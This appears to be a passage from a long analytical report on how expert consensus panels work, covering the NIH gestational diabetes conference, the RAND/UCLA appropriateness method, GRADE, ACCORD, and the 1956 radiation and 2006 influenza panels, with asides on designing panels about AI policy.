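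The 15 panelists included obstetricians, a pediatrician, statisticians, a health economist and a patient representative. They heard 16 experts and had a systematic literature review from the University of Alberta. They released the final statement about ten weeks after the draft.

The panel saw advantages in the one-step test. Women would get a diagnosis in one visit, doctors would use the same test in and out of pregnancy, and researchers could compare results across countries. But nobody knew whether the additional women it would diagnose would benefit from treatment. An NICHD trial had shown that treating mild gestational diabetes halved the number of very large babies. The panel was not convinced that women with still milder cases, whom American doctors considered healthy, would benefit as much.

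The panel also weighed how the diagnosis itself, apart from the disease, affects women. VanDorsten and colleagues cite evidence that the label may lead to more cesareans, more intensive checks on the newborn, higher costs, disruption and psychological strain. A 2025 article in the Deccan Herald adds that some women have had to change their maternity provider or planned place of birth because the diagnosis moved them into a higher-risk group. Unlike NIH's early panels, this one included costs and social effects in its stated reasoning, so critics could find them.

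The panel recommended keeping the two-step approach until better evidence arrived. Its chair, Peter VanDorsten, told reporters that it had "left the door ajar". The panel asked for studies of whether a stricter one-step threshold would identify roughly the same women as the two-step approach, whether women with milder disease benefit from treatment, what cheaper care might achieve, and how patients feel about the diagnosis.

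### An objection from the other side

The sharpest criticism came from McIntyre, chair of the association that had proposed the one-step criteria. In *Diagnosing Gestational Diabetes Mellitus* (2013), he accused the panel of wanting to "ration" the diagnosis to 5 or 6 percent of pregnancies. He was not alarmed by a figure of 15 to 20 percent, because about 30 percent of American women of childbearing age already had diabetes or prediabetes outside pregnancy. The panel, however, had objected to raising the number without evidence that the new patients would be better off. McIntyre's argument is a fair reply to a different objection, that the number of patients is too high in itself.

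McIntyre also challenged the idea that the two-step test is easier on women, saying the panel had offered no data to support it. By his figures, up to 23 percent of women need the second test, so testing 1,000 women in two steps takes as many as 1,230 visits and 1,920 blood samples. The one-step test takes 1,000 visits and 3,000 samples. Which test is the greater burden depends on whether a woman minds extra visits more than extra blood samples.

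A second visit also gives women a chance to drop out. McIntyre cites a Canadian audit in which only 36 percent of women with an abnormal first result had the recommended test. But *Trends in National Canadian Guideline Recommendations for the Screening and Diagnosis*, a review of Canada's guidelines, reports that 82 percent return and that dropout is not a major problem there.

McIntyre's best objection was that the panel wanted trials to show improvement in "clinically important health and patient-centered outcomes" but had not defined these terms. Without a definition, nobody could say in advance which result would change the panel's conclusion. He noted that two earlier trials of treatment had taken six and ten years, and he called the request for another "procrastination dressed up as science". He had a stake in the criteria because he had also been a principal investigator on the study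 behind them, but a neutral critic could have made the same complaint.

### What happened when researchers compared the definitions

VanDorsten had pointed out that funding agencies often pay for research on the gaps a panel identifies (MDedge, *Recommendations for gestational diabetes mellitus screening remain unchanged*). NICHD, which had co-sponsored the conference, paid for the largest American comparison of the two approaches. That trial, *A Pragmatic, Randomized Clinical Trial of Gestational Diabetes Screening* (Hillier et al., 2021), randomly assigned pregnant women in two health systems to one approach or the other.

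Crowther, Samuel and colleagues (2022) tested the threshold itself more cleanly in *Lower versus Higher Glycemic Criteria for Diagnosis of Gestational Diabetes*. All the women in their New Zealand trial took the same 75-gram test. The researchers randomly assigned each woman to be diagnosed by either the international association's lower limits or New Zealand's higher ones, and neither the women nor their doctors knew which. *Predictive value of OGTT parameters and clinical markers in gestational diabetes mellitus* (2026) reports a smaller trial at a Turkish hospital, which compared one-step with two-step testing.

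| Trial | Women | Diagnosed: one-step or lower limits | Diagnosed: two-step or higher limits | Large babies: one-step or lower limits | Large babies: two-step or higher limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillier and colleagues, US | 23,792 | 16.5% | 8.5% | 8.9% | 9.2% |
| Crowther and colleagues, New Zealand | 4,061 | 15.3% | 6.1% | 8.8% | 8.9% |
| Turkish trial | 1,439 | 12.9% | 11.7% | 9.4% | 9.0% |

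The American and New Zealand teams counted babies who were large for the length of the pregnancy, and the Turkish team counted those over four kilograms. None of the teams found a difference in large babies bigger than chance could explain. Hillier and colleagues also found nearly identical combined rates of stillbirth and birth injury (3.1 and 3.0 percent), and nearly identical rates of high blood pressure disorders in the mother (13.6 and 13.5 percent) and first cesareans (24.0 and 24.6 percent). So the wider definition added about 80 patients per 1,000 women without a detectable benefit to the group as a whole. The cesarean rates also don't support the panel's fear about labeling.

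In Crowther's trial, the lower limits led to more medical care. Doctors induced labor in 33.7 percent of women, compared with 30.2 percent under the higher limits, and more than twice as many women took drugs for diabetes. More newborns were treated for low blood sugar, though Crowther and colleagues think this was mostly because hospitals test the babies of diagnosed mothers more often.

The difference in how many women the two definitions diagnose also depends on who takes the tests. *One-step versus two-step screening for diagnosis of gestational diabetes mellitus*, a community trial of 28,771 women in Iran, found gestational diabetes in 9.3 percent of the one-step group and 5.4 percent of the two-step group. In the Turkish hospital, the two approaches diagnosed nearly the same share of women, so that trial provides little evidence about the effects of a wider definition.

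These results are weaker evidence against the one-step test than they seem. In the American trial, only 66 percent of women assigned to the one-step test followed the assigned screening, compared with 92 percent in the other group, although adjusting for this did not materially change the results. More importantly, the averages include all the women, while the choice of definition affects only a small minority. If treatment prevented a large baby for one in ten of the 80 extra patients per 1,000 women, there would be eight fewer large babies per 1,000. Hillier's figures are compatible with a reduction of up to about 12 per 1,000, so the trial could easily have missed a reduction of eight.

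Among women whose results fell between the two limits, Crowther and colleagues found that the 195 who received treatment had fewer large babies and less preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure, than the 178 who did not. This comparison is more trustworthy than most subgroup findings because the researchers planned it beforehand and assigned treatment at random. The groups were small, though, and Sweeting and colleagues point out that the treated women also had more babies who were small for the length of the pregnancy.

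Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from this evidence. In *Increasing clarity about benefits and harms of screening for diabetes*, the American Academy of Family Physicians took Hillier's trial to suggest that the two-step approach gives equal benefits with fewer harms. *Applying WHO2013 diagnostic criteria for gestational diabetes mellitus reveals currently untreated women*, a Danish study, concluded from Crowther's subgroup that lower limits could help women whom Danish doctors leave untreated. A planner may care most about the average across all pregnancies, while a woman whose results fall between the limits may care most about her own odds. Because the NIH panel never defined what counts as an important outcome, neither can tell from its statement whether this evidence justifies changing the definition.

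Still, the trials gave both sides much better information than they had in 2013. Researchers could run them because doctors can randomly assign each woman a threshold and count the results within months. A panel choosing between definitions of AGI could not expect a similar trial.

### Who uses which definition

The NIH panel could not make anyone adopt its definition. ACOG had favored the two-step approach before the conference and continued to do so. *The Belgian Diabetes in Pregnancy Study (BEDIP-N)* reports that the American Diabetes Association moved partway toward the panel's position by allowing either approach in its 2014 recommendations, while the World Health Organization and the Endocrine Society adopted the one-step criteria instead.

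Canada compromised in 2013. Its diabetes guidelines preferred the two-step test but set the limits where the odds of complications doubled, partly to hold down workload and cost, and accepted the one-step test as an alternative. The Australasian Diabetes in Pregnancy Society chose the one-step criteria in 2014, over the objections of Australia's college of general practitioners. RACGP, the college's news service, reported in 2025 that recorded cases in Australia had risen from 6.1 percent in 2011–12 to 19.3 percent in 2021–22, and that the rise sped up after the change. Rising obesity probably accounts for some of the increase.

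American practice has changed little. Guideline Central's *ACOG Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Guideline Summary* (2018), a directory entry updated in May 2026, still lists the 2018 bulletin as ACOG's guideline. According to The Clinical Times, ACOG's position, as updated in 2024, is that the two-step test is preferred but the one-step test is acceptable if the doctor thinks it suitable. New Zealand's higher limits were also still current in 2026, according to *Potential Impact of Revising the Diagnostic Criteria for Gestational Diabetes* (2026).

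In June 2025 the Australasian society raised its threshold from 1.75 to 2 times the average odds but kept the single test. This raised the fasting limit from 92 to about 95 milligrams per deciliter. One reason was a trial of 802 women at higher risk, in which early treatment seemed to help those above the higher limits but not those between the lower and higher limits. The society also wanted one set of limits throughout pregnancy. Sweeting and colleagues admit that some women who might have benefited from treatment will now go undiagnosed, and that "there will always be arguments for and against any specific diagnostic thresholds".

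The society had an advantage over the NIH panel because it consulted the organizations that would have to use the definition before choosing one. It met with doctors, policymakers and patients, and considered 60 written submissions on its draft. Nine organizations, including the colleges of obstetricians, midwives and pathologists, had endorsed the result by the time it appeared. The general practitioners who had objected in 2014 recognized it as an accepted clinical resource. But the society was less neutral than the panel. Several authors had built careers in the field, and a minority had received money from drug or device companies. NIH's rules would have kept the specialists among them off its panel. The society's authors disclosed these interests and, when necessary, had a colleague without a relevant interest lead the discussion.

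## The RAND/UCLA method: rating without forced agreement

NIH's panels had to agree on a text and took no formal votes. In the mid-1980s, researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which does not require agreement. Experts privately rate a treatment for hundreds of precisely described types of patient, and the organizers then work out how much the experts agree.

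The researchers wanted to know how often doctors operated on people who didn't need it, or failed to operate on people who did. They could not learn this from trials alone, because trials seldom cover the full range of patients doctors see. In *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001) call a procedure appropriate if its expected health benefit exceeds its expected harm by enough to make it worth doing, leaving cost aside. They don't consider the method a consensus method, because its purpose is to detect agreement rather than produce it.

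### Two rounds of rating

The organizers begin with a literature review, which takes at least six months of work if nobody has done one before. They include weaker studies as well as randomized trials, and tell the panelists which are which.

Meanwhile, doctors and researchers draw up the list of scenarios. One scenario from a study of heart procedures describes a patient who has severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment. Two of the patient's coronary arteries are diseased, but the upper part of the artery that supplies the front of the heart is not. The heart pumps out 30 to 50 percent of its blood with each beat, the stress test was very positive, and the surgical risk is low to moderate. Each patient should fit only one scenario, and each scenario should be narrow enough that the same decision suits everyone in it. Lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios for gallbladder removal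 to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery.

A separate document defines every term. For a European panel on endoscopy, for example, an episode of indigestion had to last at least seven days, and a new one began only after a month without symptoms or treatment.

Medical societies usually nominate the panel's seven to 15 members. Most panels mix specialties and include doctors who perform the procedure. Fitch and colleagues advise against choosing people who are domineering or have rigid views. This probably improves the meeting, but it may also exclude the strongest dissenters before anyone has measured the disagreement.

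In the first round, the panelists work at home and usually don't know who else is on the panel. They rate the procedure for each scenario from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms), imagining an average patient, doctor and hospital. With practice, they can rate 150 to 200 scenarios an hour.

The panel then meets for a day or two. Each member receives a sheet showing the panel's ratings of each scenario, with that member's own rating marked. The moderator concentrates on scenarios with widely spread ratings and tries to find out whether the panelists disagree about the treatment or are picturing different patients. In the second case, the panel can rewrite a definition or split the scenario in two. For example, panelists might separate patients with negative stress tests from those with inconclusive ones because they would treat the two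 groups differently. After the discussion, everyone privately rates every scenario again, and the moderator reminds them that they don't have to agree.

A Dutch panel on enlarged prostates also met before the first round of ratings to settle definitions and cutoffs. The panelists then disagreed very little in their first ratings. The early meeting may have helped, but they were also all urologists.

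*Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness* reports that agreement among panelists increased between rating rounds. Most classifications stayed the same, but many uncertain ones became definite. Some panelists may have cleared up misunderstandings, and others may have deferred to confident colleagues. Private ratings make deference less likely but don't eliminate it.

### The disagreement rule

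The organizers classify each scenario by the median of its second-round ratings. A median of 7 to 9 makes the procedure "appropriate", 4 to 6 "uncertain", and 1 to 3 "inappropriate". If the panel disagrees, the result is "uncertain" whatever the median. Under the usual rule, a nine-member panel disagrees if at least three members rate the scenario 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. It agrees if no more than two ratings fall outside the three-point range that contains the median. If neither condition is met, the level of agreement is "indeterminate".

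Here are four invented sets of ratings:

| Nine ratings, in order | Median | Ratings of 1–3 | Ratings of 7–9 | Level of agreement | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | 0 | 8 | Agreement | Appropriate |
| 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Agreement | Uncertain |
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Disagreement | Uncertain |
| 1, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | Disagreement | Uncertain |

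The first panel clearly favors the procedure. The second and third panels have the same median and classification, but all nine members of the second think the decision is close, while the third is split between two camps that each think the answer is fairly obvious. In the last row, six panelists favor the procedure, but three opponents are enough to keep it from being classified as appropriate. Readers need to see the ratings because the word "uncertain" covers all of these last three cases. Even a single 5 is ambiguous, since a panelist may mean that benefits and harms are about equal or that they can't judge.

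The cutoffs are conventions. RAND also tried a much stricter test, under which a nine-member panel disagreed if one member gave a 1 and another gave a 9. Under the usual rule, small differences near a boundary can decide whether a panel counts as disagreeing. Fitch and colleagues describe a panel of 12 in which six members gave ratings of 1 to 3 and six gave ratings of 6 to 8. For a panel of that size, disagreement requires at least four ratings of 1 to 3 and at least four of 7 to 9. Only two members gave a 7 or higher, so the split did not count as disagreement.

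Researchers in Madrid developed a formula that catches it. They measure the gap between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, and count a panel as disagreeing if

gap > 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance of the gap's midpoint from 5).

In the panel of 12, the percentiles were 2.3 and 6.0, a gap of 3.7. Their midpoint, 4.15, was 0.85 from the center of the scale, which put the threshold at about 3.63. The gap was slightly larger than the threshold, so the panel disagreed. The researchers chose the constants so that the formula would usually match the older rule, and it is no less arbitrary than that rule. An organizer can use either, but should choose before seeing the ratings.

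If the organizers also want to find patients who are missing out on treatment, the panel rates the appropriate scenarios again for necessity. A procedure is necessary if it would be improper not to offer it and it has a reasonable chance of a benefit that is not small. Separate terms prevent a common confusion between appropriateness and necessity, since a doctor may think a treatment is worth doing without thinking it would be wrong not to do it.

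### Would another panel have agreed?

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, set up three nine-member panels for hysterectomy and three for operations to restore blood flow to the heart. They drew members at random from specialty societies' nominees, keeping a mix of specialties. They gave the three panels for each procedure the same scenarios and compared the panels in pairs.

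| Judgment | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa for all three panels |
|---|---|---|
| Heart procedure is inappropriate, or not | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
| Heart procedure is necessary, or not | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate, or not | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

Kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters when one answer is rare. Two panels that each labeled a random 5 percent of scenarios inappropriate would still agree about 90 percent of the time, because both would leave most scenarios unlabeled.

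Fitch and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the heart panels agreed more because they had better trials to rely on. After correction for chance, however, the heart panels were no more consistent than the hysterectomy panels at identifying inappropriate procedures.

When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's ratings to real patients, the share of operations rated inappropriate varied by 100 percent depending on the panel, while the share rated necessary varied by only 20 percent. They concluded that the ratings may be useful for comparing groups of patients but should not be the only basis for deciding an individual patient's care.

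Panelists can agree and still be wrong, so it helps to compare their ratings with later evidence. When a RAND panel rated surgery to clear the arteries in the neck in 1984, its members had only one randomized trial. Six more followed over the next 14 years. According to Fitch and colleagues, the trials confirmed the ratings for 44 scenarios and refuted none. This is a good record, although those scenarios covered only about 30 percent of the operations surgeons performed.

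RAND's researchers had expected regions with more operations to have a higher share of inappropriate ones. Using the method, they found that this was generally not the case, which a national average would not have shown.

### Surgeons and everyone else

Doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it highest, followed by doctors in related specialties and then primary care doctors. Those who perform it may know better what it can do, or they may overrate their own work. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, but they do show that whoever chooses the panel's mix of specialties influences the result.

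Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of panel composition on physician ratings of appropriateness*, examined a RAND panel on surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysms, which are bulges in the body's main artery. The panel's ratings differed markedly from the recommendations of the vascular surgeons' professional societies because the vascular surgeons on the panel disagreed with the other doctors. The summary ratings did not show this disagreement.

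The usual rule can hide such a split. Suppose a panel of nine includes two vascular surgeons who rate an operation 9, and the other seven rate it 2. The rule classifies the operation as inappropriate, with agreement, even though the only two panelists who perform it strongly favor it. The organizers could avoid this by publishing the ratings by specialty. A panel on AI risk could likewise report ratings separately for employees of AI companies, academics and security officials.

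### GRADE: how sure, and how strongly

A rating of 8 shows that a panelist favors a treatment, but not whether they based that opinion on ten trials or on intuition. The GRADE system rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. Researchers began developing it in 2000, and more than 120 organizations have endorsed it or use it.

The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines certainty as how sure reviewers are that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. Reviewers rate it high, moderate, low or very low for each important outcome. They lower the rating if, for example, the studies are biased, imprecise, inconsistent or only indirectly about the question, and can raise it if the effect is large or grows with the dose.

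The panel then makes a strong or a conditional recommendation. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) advises panels to make a strong recommendation only if the benefits clearly outweigh the harms. If the evidence is of low certainty, the recommendation should be conditional except in special circumstances. Panels should also state the values behind their advice and decide the smallest difference in each outcome that patients would consider important. NIH's panel on gestational diabetes could have avoided McIntyre's best objection by doing this.

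Critics object that panels often give strong advice on weak evidence anyway. In *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) examined more than 2,500 recommendations from American heart and cancer organizations. When the evidence was low quality, heart panels that described their approach as expert opinion made strong recommendations 58 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for those that called it evidence-based. For the cancer panels, the figures were 32 and 27 percent.

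GRADE does allow exceptions, such as when a patient's life is in danger or when a treatment has uncertain benefits and might do catastrophic harm. Yao and colleagues found that only 66 of the 354 strong recommendations on weak evidence met any of the five exceptions. But some of the recommendations they judged inappropriate were advice that hardly anyone would dispute or want a trial to support, such as telling doctors to calculate the risks of a heart valve procedure for each patient and discuss them beforehand.

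The heart and cancer organizations use their own grading systems, so these figures don't show what happens when panels adopt GRADE. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* reviews guidelines, with a focus on traditional Chinese medicine. In those it classes as GRADE guidelines, 91 of 104 strong recommendations on weak evidence met an exception, compared with 19 of 504 in the traditional medicine guidelines. The two sets deal with different treatments, but the gap is so large that GRADE's rules probably account for some of it.

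### Reporting what the panel did

Readers can check a panel's procedure only if the organizers describe it, and in medicine they often don't, according to Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*. Published studies have failed to explain how the organizers chose participants, how many people answered each round, or what counted as consensus. ACCORD is a checklist of 35 items that authors should report, 21 of them about methods.

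Gattrell and colleagues developed the checklist through their own Delphi study, an anonymous survey conducted in several rounds. They recruited 72 people, of whom 51 completed the third round. Agreement on an item required support from at least 80 percent of respondents in two rounds. Gattrell and colleagues report that the project's steering committee then made the final decisions, so the vote did not bind it.

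ACCORD gives no guidance on how to run a panel, and a badly designed study can meet every item. It also covers only health research, although its companion guide, *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, suggests that it may be useful to researchers in related fields such as the social sciences. Few of its items on selection, response rates and voting rules are specific to medicine, so organizers of AI panels could adopt most of them today.

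### Writing scenarios about AI

Private ratings and a fixed rule for identifying disagreement would work as well for AI as for surgery. Writing the scenarios would be harder for AI, because experts disagree about what to measure, whereas cardiologists largely know which facts about a patient matter and how to measure them.

Suppose a panel has to rate whether a company should publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it. One panelist may picture a model that finds security flaws as well as a professional does, and another a model that mainly writes essays. The organizers could specify the model's test results, its safeguards, the abilities of models already available, and how long software companies have had to fix the flaws it found. With three levels for each of these four variables, the panel would have 81 scenarios to rate, and next year's models may not fit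 any of them. A short list of cases that officials expect to face would be more useful than every possible combination.

The scale needs changing too. A surgical patient receives both the benefits and the harms of an operation, but a company may profit from a release that harms other people. Two panelists who expect the same consequences could therefore rate the release differently, one giving it a 3 and the other an 8. It would be better to ask panelists first how likely and severe each consequence is, then whether the release is worth it, with a separate box for "cannot judge".

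Under GRADE, certainty about future systems would usually be low, because most of the evidence comes from present ones. A panel might still want to make a strong recommendation under the exception for catastrophic harm. Yao and colleagues illustrate that exception with a combination of blood thinners that weak studies had linked to serious bleeding. With AI, experts may disagree about whether the catastrophe is plausible at all, and the panel would have to settle that before using the exception.

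AI panels will also rarely have later trials to check their ratings against. Organisers can still copy the design Shekelle and colleagues used, by drawing two or three panels at random from the same list of experts and publishing the results side by side. This would cost more than a single panel, but it would show a minister how much the ratings depended on which experts were chosen.

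## Radiation in 1956 and influenza in 2006: panels whose experts did not agree

Experts who disagree can publish their disagreement, as the RAND/UCLA method allows, or hide it. In 1956 a panel of American geneticists told the public that they agreed on the fundamentals, although their estimates of the danger from radiation differed more than a thousandfold. In 2006 experts at a Canadian meeting on how influenza spreads reached no settled view, and the organizers said so. Philosophers have since used both cases to ask whether a panel can settle a scientific question.

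### The geneticists' united front

When the United States was testing nuclear bombs in the mid-1950s, officials of the Atomic Energy Commission sometimes claimed that the radiation had negligible biological effects. Hermann Muller, a geneticist who had won a Nobel Prize for related work, feared it would cause harmful mutations. Other prominent geneticists argued that evolution depends on genetic variation, so it was hard to know how much harm new mutations would do. The commission's officials answered Muller mostly by pointing out that geneticists disagreed.

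The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, asked a panel of geneticists what dose of radiation was acceptable. The panel's chairman, Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation, was not a geneticist. *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences* (Stegenga, 2014) summarizes the philosopher John Beatty's study of the panel, *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006). Weaver first encouraged the panelists to convey certainty and agreement to the public. They discussed evolutionary theory, the people irradiated at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and mathematical models, and questioned one another at length. Their estimates of the danger still differed by a factor of more than 1,000. Yet they wrote in their final report, which the *New York Times* published, that there was "no disagreement as to fundamental conclusions".

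The geneticists also averaged their estimates, which can mislead when the numbers are so far apart. Suppose three geneticists expect a dose of radiation to cause 10, 100 and 10,000 genetic defects. The mean is 3,370 and the median is 100. None of the three expects a number close to 3,370, and a reader who sees only the mean cannot tell that two of them consider it far too high.

According to Miller, Beatty found that the geneticists had two motives for hiding their disagreement. They worried that physicists would claim the subject for themselves unless geneticists presented a united front, and they believed that the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Masking Expert Disagreement*, Beatty adds that experts may need to play down their disputes to win the public's confidence if they have no good track record to point to when they disagree.

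The geneticists' fear was reasonable, since the commission was already using their disagreement against them. But if even the panel's lowest estimate was more than negligible, the geneticists could have refuted the commission by publishing the whole range. The sentence they did publish might be defensible if "fundamental" meant only that radiation causes harmful mutations. But a reader deciding whether to support bomb tests also needed to know how much harm to expect, and the panel disagreed about that.

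### Masks, respirators and "airborne" influenza

Hospitals preparing for an influenza pandemic had to choose between surgical masks, which catch droplets, and respirators, which also block fine airborne particles. The choice depended partly on how the virus travels. *The Canadian Pandemic Influenza Plan for the Health Sector* (2006) announced in June that a consensus conference would help resolve the dispute. That October, doctors, nurses, virologists and workplace safety specialists met for two days in Mississauga, Ontario.

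The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Scientific Working Meeting on Occupational Influenza Prevention and Control* records that the influenza experts brought conflicting evidence. Mark Nicas of the University of California, Berkeley, had modeled what people near a coughing patient breathe in. He found that standing more than a meter away did not prevent exposure, and he expected a pandemic strain to be airborne. A team from Queen's University had reviewed studies of mice, ferrets, prisoners and outbreaks on aircraft. They found no proof that fine particles spread influenza and thought the evidence as a whole pointed to droplets. They argued that the studies suggesting otherwise "do not constitute scientific evidence" and that officials could not responsibly rely on them.

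George Astrakianakis, a workplace safety specialist, wanted everyone who directly cared for influenza patients to wear a respirator. Some evidence favored the droplet theory. Hospitals had stopped seasonal outbreaks with only droplet and contact precautions, and participants complained that mathematical models leave out too many factors, according to the meeting report. Nobody could run the decisive experiment, because it would mean deliberately exposing people to a dangerous virus.

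The participants did not settle how influenza spreads, but most agreed that nobody had direct evidence for weighing the possible routes against one another. They also agreed that officials who have to decide without evidence should state their reasons, including the nonscientific ones.

The experts disagreed partly because they used the word "airborne" differently. Michael Gardam of the University of Toronto, who had reviewed much of the same literature as the Queen's team, used it for spread over long distances, which he thought rare if it happened at all. Tellier (2006), in *Review of Aerosol Transmission of Influenza A Virus*, focused on particle size. Coughs and sneezes produce many small particles, and larger ones shrink as they evaporate. If a nurse at the bedside catches influenza by breathing in fine particles, that is airborne spread by Tellier's standard but close contact by Gardam's.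 Gardam told CIDRAP, in *Review finds little evidence of airborne spread of flu*, that close contact "is traditionally understood to be droplet or direct or indirect contact".

Banning the word, as Chalmers recommends, would not have ended this dispute. According to CIDRAP's *Airborne flu viruses threaten health workers, expert says* (2006), Tellier thought that fine particles often spread influenza and that health workers needed respirators, while Gardam disagreed. But a ban would have focused everyone on what a hospital needs to know, which is how often bedside staff catch influenza from particles that a surgical mask lets through.

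In 2007 the agency put the question to the Council of Canadian Academies (CCA), which convenes experts to assess scientific evidence. Its panel concluded that influenza is more likely to spread by inhalation than by direct contact (CCA 2007).

### Stegenga's three criteria

Stegenga proposes three tests for any method of combining different kinds of evidence:

- **Inclusivity:** the method should take in all the available evidence.
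- **Evidential complexity:** it should judge that evidence on several relevant grounds, such as freedom from bias and relevance to the question.
- **Constraint:** it should bring people's assessments of the hypothesis closer together, at least to some degree.

A researcher can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a chemical harms children might average the effects found in every available study. The average would include all the evidence, but it would be nearly meaningless if the human studies covered only adults and the cell samples were contaminated. Constraint alone is easy to achieve, since a panel could adopt the opinion of its oldest member. It is useful only if the panel has also passed the other two tests.

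Stegenga judges that the geneticists and the influenza experts both satisfied inclusivity and evidential complexity but failed on constraint. He is a little generous about inclusivity in the influenza case. He notes that some infectious disease doctors found the clinical evidence unconvincing and complained that there were no randomized trials, but participants who dismiss most of the evidence in advance have not really considered it.

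The influenza case is also a weak test of what panels can do. Stegenga calls the meeting a consensus conference, but the agency called it a "preliminary scientific working meeting" and published a summary of the discussion, not a joint statement. He adds that similar meetings in the United States, in Britain and at the World Health Organization were equally inconclusive. Still, the CCA's panel achieved some constraint a year later by judging one route more probable than another without claiming certainty. The geneticists present a different problem because they appeared to have achieved constraint. To tell real constraint from a united front, an outsider would need to see what the panelists privately thought before and after the discussion, which RAND's two rounds of ratings would have recorded.

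According to Stegenga, the three criteria do not include getting the right answer because checking the answer would require some independent sign of the truth. In the cases that go to panels, such a sign would usually be one more piece of evidence on the same question, and someone would have to weigh all the evidence again. Predictions do not always help either. If a panel concludes that a drug relieves a symptom, doctors can prescribe it and see what happens, but their observations in ordinary practice are less reliable than the controlled studies the panel already had.

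This argument holds only while the later evidence is no better than the earlier evidence. Later trials of neck artery surgery, for example, tested the RAND panel's ratings. The geneticists never got such a test, and more than half a century after their report, Beyea wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that scientists were still debating the risks of low doses. Many questions about future AI systems will resemble the radiation case, at least until the systems exist.

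### Too early or too late

Miriam Solomon objects that the NIH program's conferences are almost necessarily badly timed. If a panel meets before researchers have agreed, the evidence is usually still too contentious for it to settle anything, and if it meets afterward, the researchers have already settled the question themselves. Stegenga quotes her conclusion that the "window for usefulness" is small. The window lasts from when there is enough evidence to reach a conclusion until researchers reach it.

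One of Solomon's examples is NIH's 1994 conference on stomach ulcers. For about 30 years, doctors had agreed that excess acid caused ulcers. In 1984 the scientist Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* and cured himself with antibiotics to show they were wrong. By the time NIH's panel met, major clinical trials had taken place, and researchers and many leading doctors accepted the use of antibiotics. Solomon makes a similar point about a 2002 conference on hepatitis C, whose panel she thinks repeated what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recommended the year before.

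On this view, panels spread knowledge. Fins (2016), reviewing Solomon's book *Making Medical Knowledge*, describes their role as giving a trusted endorsement to results that researchers had already agreed on and translating them for a wider audience. Solomon also asks why doctors should deliberate as a group when a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of existing studies, would be quicker and at least as good. Stegenga doubts that a meta-analysis would be as good. Different meta-analyses of the same hypothesis can reach contradictory conclusions, so they may also fail to constrain what experts conclude.

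Solomon is probably right that no panel can make up for missing evidence. But her dilemma is weaker if agreement comes in degrees. The CCA's panel could tell hospitals which route of transmission was more likely without settling how influenza spreads.

### The reply: three kinds of consensus

In *Explicating different ways of consensus making at the interface*, Kosolosky and Van Bouwel (2014) think Solomon overlooks part of what the panels did. They distinguish an academic consensus, which experts in a field reach among themselves, from an interface consensus, which experts reach together with laypeople, officials and others who will use the result. They accept that some academic consensus has to come first, but deny that the interface stage merely publicizes it.

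Kosolosky and Van Bouwel compare a panel's answers to a map. Passengers on the Paris Metro need to know which stations a line connects, and a map that also showed exact distances would be more accurate but harder to use. Likewise, researchers may agree that a drug works without having asked what patients and doctors need to know. The 1994 panel recommended antibiotics for infected patients with ulcers, but found too little evidence to treat infected people without ulcers. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel argue that in the hepatitis case, the FDA's approval showed at best that a drug was better than a placebo, whereas the NIH panel asked which therapy was best and which patients should have it.

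They also object that Solomon discusses only two of more than 150 conferences and does not show that these are typical. They ask why, if panels only repeat what researchers already think, the first Danish medical consensus conference on breast cancer screening, in 1983, reached a different conclusion from NIH's in 1977. The question is fair, although six years of new research might explain some of the difference.

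There is a middle position between Solomon and her critics. The 1994 and 2002 panels probably added no new scientific findings to the literature. The FDA's notice about hepatitis C, for example, already covered combinations of drugs, so the panel's advice on therapy was less novel than Kosolosky and Van Bouwel suggest. But the public session on the last morning improved the hepatitis statement. A video recording shows that audience members spoke more than 50 times. They challenged outdated figures, asked about doses for particular groups and pointed to missing studies, and the panel used some of these comments in its final text. Most of the speakers seem to have been academics. One patient representative asked the panel to advise people with hepatitis C to avoid alcohol altogether until researchers knew how much was safe.

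This seems to be the best interpretation of the two conferences, and it supports the part of NIH's procedure that a meta-analysis cannot replace. It supports involving the public less strongly, because so few members of the public spoke.

The third kind is meta-consensus, which Kosolosky and Van Bouwel use to mean agreement on the procedure, or on "how to disagree", even where people cannot agree on the answer. In a broader sense, a group has a meta-consensus if it agrees on what the dispute is about, which positions are reasonable and what evidence would bear on them. The influenza experts had a partial meta-consensus. They agreed that direct evidence was missing, but not on whether animal studies and models counted as evidence, or on what "airborne" meant.

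### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Miller's test is for outsiders to ask whether knowledge best explains the experts' agreement. The geneticists fail this test, and Miller classes them with experts who agree for reasons unrelated to the truth, because they would probably have presented a united front however dangerous radiation was.

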